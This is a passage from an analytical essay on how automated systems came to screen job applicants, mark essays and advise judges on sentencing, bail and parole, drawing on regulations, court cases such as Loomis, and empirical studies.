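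Most seem to have done so. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. They could not say how many of the rest had broken the law, since an employer without an audit may have no covered tool. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had found one problem among 32 companies, where the comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 possible violations. Fines can reach $1,500 a day for each violation (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but they deter little if the city rarely checks for violations.

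Other American rules, in Illinois, California and Connecticut, concentrate on outcomes and do not require anyone to read applications. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell applicants when they use it. California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, apply existing discrimination law to automated systems and require employers to keep the records for four years. Mills reports that Connecticut has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim.

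Colorado goes somewhat further. Its legislature passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and in 2026 replaced it with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. The new law drops the original law's duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, but it gives job applicants the same limited chance to ask for human review that it gives borrowers.

| Rule | Main duty | Role reserved for a person |
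|---|---|---|
| Uniform Guidelines (1978) | Justify procedures that exclude a group disproportionately | None |
| New York City | Publish yearly bias audits and notify candidates | None |
| Illinois | Avoid discriminatory effects and give notice | None |
| California civil rights rules | Avoid discrimination and keep records | None |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Give notice and explain adverse decisions | Review on request, with exceptions |
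| United Kingdom | Give notice and let candidates contest solely automated decisions | Review on request |

Review on request suits loans better than jobs. A bank that wrongly refused a borrower can still lend to her without taking money from anyone else. An employer with one vacancy may have filled it by the time a reviewer reads the file, and if the job is still open, hiring the rejected applicant means turning down a finalist. If one in ten of the 950 rejected applicants asked for a review, the manager would have 95 more applications to read, almost twice the original shortlist.

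In March 2026 the British data protection regulator, the ICO, told employers either to involve a person meaningfully in the decision about every candidate or to admit that software decides and provide the safeguards. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm that advises employers, expects many employers with large numbers of applicants to choose the second option because meaningful human involvement is so demanding. The ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) reports that the regulator wrote to 16 organisations that were probably automating such decisions, and that all of them agreed to act on its recommendations. If DLA Piper is right, enforcement will make employers more honest about automated rejection without making it less common. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that European data protection authorities have chosen automated recruitment for joint enforcement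 in 2027.

### When practice changed

American courts had rules for selection procedures by 1971. A program was choosing all of St George's interviewees by 1982, and searchable résumé databases spread from the late 1980s. The large field experiments on AI interviews came only in 2025. Employers adopted automated screening before that evidence existed, so proof of capability cannot have triggered the change, although Meehl's comparisons had long given them reason to think a formula would do no worse than a person.

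Workload is an explanation that fits the dates better. Franglen wanted to save his colleagues work. The employers in the British study used their tools mainly where they had many applicants, and some had dropped automation because they no longer needed it. Applying for jobs became easy before reading the applications did. Language models now write applications as well as score them, so employers receive more applications and find it harder to do without a shortlist.

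Employers chose to buy the software, but many did not decide that it should reject people without anyone reading their applications. That happened gradually, as managers spent their time on the candidates at the top of the list. Liability has so far done little to reverse it, partly because vendors and employers can both say that the manager made the final decision. If Mobley's claim succeeds, vendors will be liable for the ranking itself. They might then insure it, as the maker of IDx-DR insured its diagnoses, or test it more carefully. Either would cost them much less than paying someone to read all 1,000 applications.

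## Cost and the second reader in grading

Hiring software decided which applicants a manager would see, but essay-marking programs took over the judgement itself. They first replaced one of two readers, and later most of the remaining readers. Ellis Page, a former English teacher, began work on computer grading at the University of Connecticut in December 1964, according to his *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967).

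### Predicting teachers' marks

Lamoreaux's *Robo-Grader* describes a first trial on 272 essays by pupils in grades 8 to 12, in which at least four teachers judged each essay. Page's program could measure only surface features, such as the number of words, sentence length and punctuation. A regression, a statistical method for fitting weights, then found the combination of these features that best predicted the teachers' marks.

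Suppose five pupils write essays of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words, and their teacher gives them 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5 out of 5. A formula that awards one mark per hundred words matches the teacher on four essays and is one mark off on the other. But if the weakest pupil copied out the same 100 words five times, the formula would raise the mark from 1 to 5, which no teacher would do. The formula doesn't measure what the teacher was looking for. Length predicted quality in these essays only because pupils with more to say wrote more, and the formula would stop matching the teacher's marks once pupils knew how it worked.

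Teachers are also an inconsistent standard. Education Week (1995) cites Page's point that two judges' marks correlate at only about 0.50 to 0.60. Each mark reflects both a judgment that readers share and one reader's quirks. If two readers correlate at 0.55, a program that reproduced the shared judgment perfectly would correlate with either of them at only about 0.74, the square root of 0.55. A program can therefore be well short of perfect and still agree with a reader better than a second reader does.

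That made it a plausible replacement for the second reader, whose job was to even out the quirks of the first. But in the 1960s pupils wrote by hand, so someone had to type every essay into the computer, and Page put the project aside.

### From two readers to a sample

The Graduate Management Admission Test (GMAT), an entrance exam for business schools, used to have two people score each essay on a six-point scale. If their scores differed by more than a point, a third person read the essay. In February 1999, a program called e-rater, made by the Educational Testing Service (ETS), replaced one of the first two readers. The Daily Pennsylvanian (1999) reported that the exam's owner had first let several companies try their software on its essays.

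When a human reader gave an essay 4 and e-rater gave it 5, both scores counted, so the reader could not overrule the program. A gap of two points still brought in another human reader. The change removed about half of the human readings but left every candidate with a human reader. *An Evaluation of IntelliMetric™ Essay Scoring System* (Rudner, Garcia and Welch, 2005), a report for the exam's owner, calls the GMAT the first large-scale test to use automated essay scoring. It acknowledges that the change was controversial, but says that most people had by then accepted such programs as a complement to expert readers, not a replacement for them.

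Texas went further by having an automated engine be the first to score every written answer on its state school tests, called STAAR. The Texas Education Agency sends at least 25% of the answers to people as well. The engine learned from 3,000 answers that people had scored in two rounds. Texas redesigned the tests in 2023 to include six to seven times as many written answers. Using only human scorers would have cost up to $20 million more a year, according to The Austin Chronicle.

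People score the answers on which the engine has low confidence and those with unusual language, and the agency uses their scores to monitor the engine. When a person scores an answer, that score becomes the official one, as ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts* explains to schools.

The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the agency hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and needed fewer than 2,000 in 2024. The Austin Chronicle reported a drop of almost 10,000 scorers, from about 15,000, and a net saving of about $9.8 million. The two counts can't cover the same group of people, but both imply a cut of about two-thirds.

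| Arrangement | Essays that a person reads | Human readings per 1,000 essays |
|---|---|---|
| Two human readers | All | 2,000, plus third readings |
| GMAT from 1999 | All | 1,000, plus third readings |
| Texas from 2024 | At least 25% | At least 250 |

Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports that the scoring engine met the agency's standards for every question on a random sample of answers. The engine did poorly on the answers it had flagged as uncertain, which is a good sign, because people then scored them. The greater danger is an answer that the engine scores wrongly without flagging it. A random sample will catch some of these, but it would contain few essays written to fool the engine.

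### Nonsense essays

The best-known evidence for automated scoring came from a 2012 study by Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner, funded by the Hewlett Foundation. Nine scoring systems, eight of them commercial, were trained on essays that people had already marked and then scored new ones. The data covered about 22,000 essays on eight questions from six American states. Shermis and Hamner concluded that the programs' scores were similar to those of human readers.

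Les Perelman, who had directed writing programmes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected that several of the eight sets contained answers only about a paragraph long, and that markers had graded some of them for content rather than writing. He also thought the comparison favoured the machines. The study compared human readers with each other, but compared the programs with a final score derived from the readers' marks, which is steadier than a single reader's marks. If two readers correlate at 0.55, a program as erratic as a reader would also correlate with either of them at 0.55, but with their average at about 0.62, so it would look like a better marker even though it was not.

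In 2014 Perelman and students from MIT and Harvard built the BABEL generator, which turns a few keywords into pages of grammatical nonsense. A commercial grading program called MY Access! gave one of its essays 5.4 out of 6. ETS's researchers had published a similar finding in 2001. They had invited experts to trick e-rater, and one earned a top score by repeating the same few paragraphs dozens of times.

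These essays prove that the programs did not understand what they scored, but not that the programs scored honest essays badly. They also show the purpose of the remaining human reader. On the GMAT, that reader would have given a BABEL essay the lowest mark, and the essay would have gone to another person because the human and machine scores differed so much. In Texas, nobody reads such an essay unless the engine flags it or it happens to be in the sample.

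### Language models and trained markers

Current language models are much less likely to be fooled by BABEL, but results have varied widely in tests of how well they match human markers. In *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 studies and found agreement ranging from 0.00 to 0.97, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Many results fell below 0.70, a common benchmark for automated scoring. Most of the studies used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are now old models.

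A stricter test used 761 psychology assignments that staff at three British universities had marked in the ordinary way. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark them in March 2026. At Cambridge, the best model's marks had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the staff's, well within the range of 0.47 to 0.93 that earlier research found between pairs of human markers in psychology. At Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan, the best models reached only 0.46 and 0.43.

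All three models gave middling marks too often. When staff marked two assignments 10 points apart, the models' marks differed by only about 2.5 to 3 points on average. The models' combined mark was about 12 points below the staff mark for first-class work, and almost as far above it for work that staff had marked below 50. Some of this would happen with human markers too. An essay gets a very high mark partly on merit and partly because its marker happened to like it, so a second person will usually mark it lower. But if two people's marks correlate at between 0.47 and 0.93 and are spread equally widely, a 10-point gap in one person's marks becomes an average gap of 4.7 to 9.3 points in the other's. The models' marks were much more compressed than that. Telling the models to avoid the problem did not help, though they had no marked examples to learn from, which a new examiner would normally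 get.

Using a second model as the second reader did little good. Two readers are more reliable than one when they make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. Corsi and colleagues found that all three models erred in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments, compared with the 18.8% expected if their errors were independent. Averaging the models' marks was no more reliable than using the best model's marks alone.

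If a model was always a few points too harsh, a university could add those points back. But it would have to measure the error locally, because the models in the three-university study were too severe, while Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) describes research in which AI was on average too generous. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* cites a more successful project, with over 91% agreement with benchmark marks across tens of thousands of responses, and points out that human markers get tired and their standards drift. However, the association represents the industry and does not say what kinds of questions were marked, and short factual answers are far easier to mark than essays.

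Errors that fall on particular groups are harder to excuse. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, used a language model to score 12,100 English essays by test-takers with 11 first languages. The model gave speakers of European languages higher scores than speakers of East Asian ones, even when the test's own markers had placed their essays in the same band of ability. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) found larger scoring errors for non-native writers when the model had correctly identified them as non-native. Removing names from scripts would not prevent this, because the model can infer that a writer is non-native from the writing.

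Human markers have biases too, but hundreds of examiners do not all have the same ones. *Principles of AI use in marking*, Williamson's working paper for England's exam regulator, cites the argument that the public forgives random marking errors more readily than systematic ones, because exams exist to replace favouritism. A harsh examiner affects only the pupils who happen to be assigned to them, whereas if one model marks a whole country's essays and undervalues one group, everyone in that group loses marks.

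### Refusals in Australia and England

Australia's curriculum authority, ACARA, planned to have both a computer and a person mark the writing part of NAPLAN, the national school tests, in 2018. It wanted to reassure people that the computer's marks were comparable, and education ministers agreed in principle in September 2017, according to The Armidale Express. ACARA had said in 2015 that research showed automated scoring was as good as human marking or better. The New South Wales education minister, Rob Stokes, said he was unconvinced, according to The Border Mail, and teachers' unions campaigned against the plan. Perelman reviewed it and advised against even the double marking until there were further studies.

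In December 2017 the ministers decided not to use automated scoring. Their statement, reproduced in the NSW Teachers Federation's *Robo-Marking offline…for now* (2018), left room to reconsider after further research. Opponents had good reason to object even to double marking, although it would have kept a person reading every essay and produced some of the research the ministers wanted. Paying for both markers made little sense as a permanent arrangement, and if the scores had matched, ACARA would have had a strong case for dropping the human.

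Ofqual, England's exam regulator, told exam boards in September 2023 that they may not use AI as the sole marker of a student's work. Its rules define an assessor as a person (Gateway Qualifications, *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*). Ofqual (2024) also justifies the ban as a precaution, because bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make marks unfair. It was cautious after the public anger over the algorithm that set exam grades in 2020. Ofqual revised its policy paper in July 2026 but kept the same approach.

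The word "sole" could have created the same loophole as in French and European data law, where a quick signature was sometimes enough. Williamson reads the rules more strictly, as also excluding AI as the primary marker, but says that how much human involvement is enough is still an open question. According to the working paper, published in January 2026, a second marker is unlikely to see an exam script in England unless it is picked for a quality check or someone queries the result. The GMAT's compromise would therefore save little there, because an exam board usually has no second reader to replace with a program. The board would have to either pay for the program on top of the examiner or remove the only person who reads the script.

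Having the examiner check the AI's mark would not solve this. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) quotes the working paper's argument that a thorough check leaves no gain in efficiency. Errors get through if the check is less thorough. Wonkhe also describes an experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers saw a piece of work with a deliberately wrong mark. When the mark was too harsh, the teachers' corrections ended up 22% further from the right mark if they believed an AI, rather than a colleague, had given it.

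Universities, which set their own marking rules, have a legal reason to be cautious about AI marking. The body that hears students' complaints in England and Wales may not question academic judgement, which protects universities from endless disputes over marks. But Wonkhe argues that this protection depends on an expert having formed a view of the work. A student who could not argue that an essay deserved 65 instead of 58 could still ask whether anyone had read it. Appeals pose a similar difficulty for national exams. Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reports that Ofqual's head, Ian Bauckham, told MPs the system of second human reviews would be hard to run if AI had been the primary marker.

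### Being read and getting feedback

Students and staff at the three universities described human marking as part of a "social contract", according to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*. Students put effort into an essay expecting someone who knows the subject to read it, and many said they would feel cheated if AI marked it. On this view, marking is part of the relationship between teacher and pupil, so even a perfectly accurate program would leave the student without a reader. Weizenbaum had a similar worry about machine therapy, but here there is some evidence that the harm occurs. FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* describes a randomised trial in which pupils felt less motivated when their teachers had an AI assistant, and those with weaker teachers also did worse in final exams. Teachers used the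 assistant for much more than marking, so the trial does not show what AI marking alone would do.

The argument for keeping a human grader because of their relationship with the student is much stronger for a classroom essay than for a national exam, whose examiner will never meet the candidate. Someone who took the GMAT in 1998 had two readers but no relationship with either. Exam candidates can expect competent grading and a person who can answer for the mark, which are different reasons for keeping a human.

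The case for automation in the classroom rests on speed. Page began by hoping to give pupils quick feedback. A teacher with 120 pupils who spends ten minutes on each essay needs 20 hours to mark one assignment, so pupils write few essays and get comments after they have stopped thinking about the work. Ravitch (2013) describes software that returns a grade at once and lets the student revise and resubmit. Imperfect comments on a draft may be worth having if pupils would otherwise get none. The quality need not be poor, either. When the Cambridge-led team cut AI feedback to the length of a human marker's, staff and students found it hard to tell the two apart.

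A school can use software to comment on drafts and a teacher to decide the final mark, which gives pupils both quick feedback and a human reader. But pupils may revise to suit the program. If it rewards length, as in the example of the copied paragraph, they will learn to pad their writing. The language models in the three-university study had some of the same problem. Their combined marks tracked 20 of 33 surface features of the writing, while the staff's marks tracked five.

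### From Page to Texas

Page was predicting teachers' marks with a computer by 1966, but no large-scale test used a program to score essays until 1999. Agreement with human readers was probably not enough to bring about the change. By 1999, GMAT candidates typed their essays, so scoring one by computer no longer meant paying a typist.

Cost also came first in Texas. By 2022, the state's education commissioner was telling lawmakers that automated scoring would keep the new tests within budget. The agency's proof-of-concept study came later, using answers from spring 2023. The budget was the reason for automating the scoring, though the study may have been a condition for going ahead.

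Each institution announced what it was doing, so drift explains little here. No single exam removed its readers one after another. The GMAT kept its human reader until a new version of the exam, introduced in 2023, dropped the essay. Texas built on the GMAT's precedent and went a step further on a different test, which had far more answers to score.

In Australia, ministers refused automated grading in 2017, even though their own testing authority claimed that the programs graded as well as people. In England, the rule has held while language models have improved greatly. Each script there has only one human reader, so an exam board can make the large saving only by removing that reader.

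## Advice and judgment in sentencing, bail and parole

Judges' role is more secure than that of England's examiners, which depends on rules that a regulator could rewrite. No American or European court lets a machine pass a criminal sentence, although formulas have been used to advise on releasing prisoners since 1933, when Illinois began giving its parole board forecasts based on Burgess's method. Legislatures, commissions and companies have since supplied judges with tables, scores and recommendations. Some of this advice has changed who goes to jail, although the formal rule that judges pass sentence is almost the same.

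### D'Amato's computer judge

A year after Weizenbaum argued that computers ought not to judge people, D'Amato (1977), in *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?*, asked what society would gain and lose if they did. D'Amato, a law professor at Northwestern University, imagined a program that held the facts of a state's reported cases, with each case marked +1 if the plaintiff had won and −1 if the defendant had. A regression would estimate how strongly each fact was associated with a win for the plaintiff. A lawyer could then enter the facts of a new case and get a score. A score near 1 would mean that existing law clearly favoured the plaintiff, and a score near zero would mean that the case was close. Juries would still establish the facts, and a higher court could promise to review any case that scored between −0.05 and 0.05.

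He suspected that some of what people value as human judgment is bias, such as a judge's unconscious liking for deferential litigants. He thought a computer would be unbiased unless someone programmed bias into it. The admissions program at St George's, written soon afterwards, is a counterexample because it got its bias from the selection panel's past decisions.

D'Amato wanted to start with disputes about procedure, such as which state's law applies to a car accident. Litigants spend a great deal on these, and he thought most people would rather have a cheap, prompt answer than a right one. He wrote that criminal cases would be the worst place to begin. The public would resist, and when someone is on trial for their life, getting the decision right matters more than saving money. A computer that must follow the law could also never acquit a defendant in defiance of it, as juries sometimes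 do.

Saving money is a weaker reason to automate judging than to automate lending. D'Amato's main complaint about Weizenbaum was that most people cannot afford a therapist, so refusing them a machine leaves them with nothing. He admitted that this argument does not apply to judges, because the parties to a case do not pay them.

### Whether a judge must be able to stand in the dock

Weizenbaum never explained why a machine should not sentence people even if it always chose the right sentence. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that in a democracy, the people who judge should be exposed to the same process and consequences as the people they judge. A juror who votes to convict could one day be a defendant, so the verdict is a form of self-rule. A machine does not meet this condition because it has no liberty to lose. They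 suggest that the legal system will be ready for mach​ine judges when it also has machine defendants.

This objection is meant to hold even if a machine outperforms people on every measure. *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) adds that being able to trade places makes mercy possible, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle.

The argument suits juries better than judges. A judge who has never been poor runs little real risk of standing trial for shoplifting. Being formally subject to the same law may not give that judge much sympathy for the defendant, but if the argument requires a real risk, many human judges fail the test. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, objects that trading places matters because of what it achieves, and that AI judges might achieve the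 same ends by other means. For instance, the prospect of trading places may restrain judges from imposing on others what they would not accept themselves, but a machine with no privileges to protect may not need that restraint.

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, takes the opposite approach and asks only whether the output is good enough. In his test, a program and, say, ten average judges decide the same ten cases, and a panel of experts reads the opinions without knowing who wrote them. If the program's opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average judge's do, he would accept it as a judge, much as a law firm promotes an associate whose drafts no longer need correcting. He thinks a machine's lack of feeling should not matter if people in a blind test found its sentences wiser and more compassionate than a judge's.

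Persuasion is a sensible measure where standards are what Moor called fuzzy. But Volokh's program would build the best argument for each possible result and pick the most persuasive, so his test, like Moor's, could pass a machine that argues well but makes bad decisions. Programs also change, and Bloomberg Law's *AI Can Assist Human Judges, but It Can't Replace Them Yet* reports a warning that a model designed to reflect human values can evolve in ways its designers would find deeply problematic. Volokh's suggestion of repeating the test every three years would help only if the model stayed the same between tests.

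The two sides disagree about what a trial is for. Volokh's test is the right kind of evidence if the purpose is to reach sound results, but if a trial is also a way for citizens to govern one another, a machine could pass every test and still be the wrong judge. Language models have made this choice more practical. In a 2025 experiment, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to federal judges. The model followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant seemed, while the judges had done roughly the reverse. D'Amato had predicted that a computer would follow precedent more faithfully than any judge, but someone who values mercy might prefer the judges.

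### Paper rules that narrowed discretion

Paper tables limited American judges long before anyone offered them AI. In the early 1970s the federal parole board adopted a score based on nine facts about a prisoner, including earlier convictions, employment and heroin use. A table combined the score with the seriousness of the crime to give a usual range of months in prison. Parole examiners could go outside the range if they gave reasons.

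Judge Marvin Frankel complained in 1973 that federal judges had almost unlimited freedom in sentencing, and proposed a commission to write rules. Congress created one in 1984. Its guidelines took effect in November 1987 with a grid of 43 offence levels and six categories of criminal record, 258 cells in all. The example below applies recent versions of the guidelines to someone who robbed a bank of a small sum without a weapon.

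| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Robbery | Level 20 |
| The money belonged to a bank | Add 2 levels |
| Early guilty plea | Subtract 3 levels |
| Final offence level | 19 |
| Two earlier sentences, worth 3 points and 2 points | Category III |
| Range in that cell | 37 to 46 months |

If the robber had brandished a gun, the offense level would have risen by five and the range would have become 63 to 78 months. A clerk could do this arithmetic, but the judge still had to decide whether there was a gun and then choose a sentence within the range, which spanned nine months without a gun and 15 with one. For 18 years judges could sentence outside the range only in unusual circumstances, so a commission had in effect made much of the decision in advance.

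The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005 because judges had been finding facts, such as the presence of a gun, that raised the maximum sentence, and the Constitution gives defendants the right to have a jury find those facts. The decision was not based on the grid's accuracy. It returned discretion to judges, but it also led to the wider differences between them that Huq described. In recent years fewer than half of federal sentences have fallen within the guideline range.

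### Risk scores and the Loomis case

A risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime or miss a court date. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces Kentucky's points system of March 2011, which had 12 questions. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, an earlier failure to appear in court added 2, earlier misdemeanour convictions added 2, and the lack of a verified means of support added 1. A defendant with all four scored 12, which was moderate risk. A history of drug or alcohol abuse raised that score to 14, which was high risk. Judges saw the risk category but not the score.

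COMPAS, a commercial tool, is harder to check because it uses many more inputs and its maker keeps the formula secret. In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge cited the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge a secret formula and that his rating was based on the behaviour of a group.

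The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in July 2016. *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (Bradley, 2016) allows judges to consider a score as one factor. The score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing a score must also warn judges about its limits. France's stricter 1978 rule for courts would probably have excluded the score.

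ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* quotes the law professor Christopher Slobogin, who doubted that judges could follow these instructions. Other things being equal, he said, a high score makes the minimum sentence much less likely. The judge in Loomis's case later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. An appeal court cannot test that statement about a single defendant, but researchers can test the influence of scores across thousands of defendants by comparing people just above and just below a cut-off.

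### Predicted gains and results in Virginia

The case for scores rested partly on a 2018 study of bail in New York City by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. They trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand cases to predict which defendants would miss their court dates. Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers made use of the fact that some judges are stricter than others but hear similar cases. Starting with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, they had the algorithm pick the riskiest to jail until the release rate matched a stricter judge's, then compared its results with that judge's. They estimated that following the algorithm could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing missed court dates.

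These estimates assume that the algorithm decides, but in practice judges kept the final say. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studies Virginia, which introduced risk scores for sentencing nonviolent and sex offenders in the early 2000s. Nonviolent offenders who scored low enough were recommended for an alternative to prison or jail. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The scores therefore influenced sentencing, though judges diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative.

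Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible and ineligible offenders before and after the change to measure its overall effect. Judges had given less prison time to people with low scores and more to people with high scores, but the total for nonviolent offenders stayed the same. Reoffending should have fallen if the scores had helped judges identify dangerous offenders, but they found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

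Age was much of the explanation. Young people reoffend more, so being young raises a risk score substantially, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they think the young are less to blame. If a 19-year-old and a 45-year-old are convicted of the same theft, the scores may support prison for the younger, while many judges would sooner imprison the older. Use of the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and the increase would have been 15 points if judges had always followed it.

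Not all of this leniency was error. Kleinberg and colleagues' method scores a judge on one outcome, but a sentence also has to reflect blame, so a judge who spares a risky teenager may have predicted the risk correctly. The tool's predictions were also weak, explaining less than 3% of the variation in reoffending even under ideal conditions.

*The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, by Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, compares defendants booked just before and just after a court adopted a risk assessment score. After the change, more defendants were released without having to pay bail. Violent reoffending before trial did not increase, though nonviolent reoffending may have risen slightly.

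### Kentucky and the blame for a mistake

When judges set money bail, defendants who cannot pay stay in jail. McKay describes Keith White, a Kentucky man who spent 83 days in jail before trial because he could not raise $7,500. People can see a judge's mistake when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a jailed defendant would have behaved well if released.

From June 2011, a new Kentucky law recommended no money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. In the months before, these defendants had made up 90% of cases, but judges had released only 32% of them without money bail. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Because the risk calculation did not change, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) could separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a risk score.

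Lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about half. Some judges had probably ignored the forecasts until the law required their use. After allowing for this, Albright attributes a 30–40% rise in lenient decisions in borderline cases to the recommendation itself. The most telling cases were minor charges against people with no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a formula to see that these defendants were low risk, yet the share given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points. Albright argues that the recommendation moved some of the blame for a bad outcome from the judge to the legislature.

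Something similar may have happened in Virginia. The only change the tool for sex offenders allowed was longer sentences for those with high scores, but sentences fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover to be lenient.

Leaving judges free to ignore advice also allowed new inequalities. In an earlier version of the Kentucky study, Albright (2024) found that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Before the law, judges had treated the two groups similarly at similar scores. Most of the gap came from differences between judges, since those who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. Defendants with the same score and recommendation therefore had different chances of release, depending partly on their county.

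Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested whether judges who overrule a bail algorithm have relevant information that it lacks. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, their data come from one US city and begin in October 2016. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it would have, and most of those judges did no better than chance. The other 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information unavailable to the algorithm and to react less to dramatic events.

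This is stronger evidence against judges than the Virginia study, because bail has a narrower purpose than sentencing. A judge setting bail is supposed to consider whether the defendant will return to court and stay out of trouble, not how much punishment he deserves. The evidence supports giving most judges less freedom to override. But to know which judges to trust, a court would have to rank them by their results, and judges value their independence from that kind of supervision.

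### Rules for judges who use AI

The EU's AI Act classes software as high-risk if it helps judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case. One of its recitals says that AI may support judges but the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". The duties for such systems, including human oversight, were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

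China's Supreme People's Court went further in December 2022, telling courts that AI may not decide cases in place of judges however far the technology advances, that its output is for reference only, and that judges bear the responsibility. Few reservations are so explicit that better technology will not change them. Practice may be less clear-cut, since the *South China Morning Post* had reported in July 2022 that judges had to consult an AI system on every case and explain in writing if they rejected its recommendation, which made agreeing easier.

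In England and Wales, guidance revised in October 2025 lets judges use AI for tasks such as summarising text, advises against relying on it for legal research, and holds them personally responsible for anything issued in their name. Smith's *No judicial drones* describes how twelve British judges, including five from the UK Supreme Court, recently discussed the technology. It also cites polls suggesting that judges around the world have started using chatbots to draft decisions.

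AI is most likely to drift from advising judges to deciding for them when it drafts their orders. In October 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, disclosed that people working for them had used AI to prepare court orders that were full of errors, and that both judges had withdrawn. Lawyers noticed because the orders misquoted cases and described things that had not happened. A better model would not have made these errors, and the orders would have stood under a judge's name.

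### Arbitration by AI

Volokh expected the public to try AI judging in arbitration, where the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute. Since November 2025 the American Arbitration Association has offered an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents without a hearing. Both sides must choose it. The system analyses the claims and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews and can change before signing. A start-up called Arbitrus offers arbitration with no human decision-maker. French law would not allow that in a domestic case, because the arbitrator must be a natural person.

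These are close to the disputes D'Amato would have picked, in which a business values a fast answer more than a perfect one. The parties also pay for their arbitrator, so automation saves them money. Their consent partly answers the role-reversal objection, because people who choose a machine are governing themselves in a different way. That answer is weaker when a company writes the choice into a consumer contract that few people read.

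### Why judges still sentence

People kept making parole decisions after Illinois began using Burgess's method to predict who would succeed on parole, so accurate forecasting was not enough to take those decisions away from them. The strictest limits on judges came from the federal sentencing guidelines, a printed grid of sentence ranges that took effect in 1987. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory because, as mandatory rules, they violated the Sixth Amendment right to a jury trial. Risk scores spread after that, also as advice.

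Constitutions are an obvious obstacle to replacing judges with machines. Volokh thinks it would take an amendment to replace most American judges, whereas a bank can replace its loan officers by changing its policy. He makes an exception for some posts that Congress created by statute, but Congress has not given those to machines either. Parole boards are a better test of whether constitutions are the only obstacle, because a legislature can abolish them. When Congress ended parole for new federal crimes in 1987, it replaced parole with sentences that had a largely fixed release date, not with a formula for deciding whom to release.

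Liability has worked differently here than in medicine. American judges generally can't be sued over their rulings, so a company that insured its software would not reduce their liability. They do risk blame, however. In Kentucky, where voters elect judges, sharing that blame with the legislature changed how judges ruled, though they still made the decisions.

Louisiana has come closest to crossing the boundary between advice and judgment. Since August 2024 its prisoners can go before the parole board only if a computerised score rates them a low risk. ProPublica reported in 2025 that Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old, lost his chance of a hearing because the score, which ignores prisoners' efforts to reform themselves, put him at moderate risk. The board still decides whom to release among those who qualify, but for everyone above the cut-off the score is final. Legislators adopted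 the rule as part of a campaign to keep more people in prison for longer, an aim the score could serve by blocking hearings, without predicting risk any better.

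## Speed and human control in military targeting

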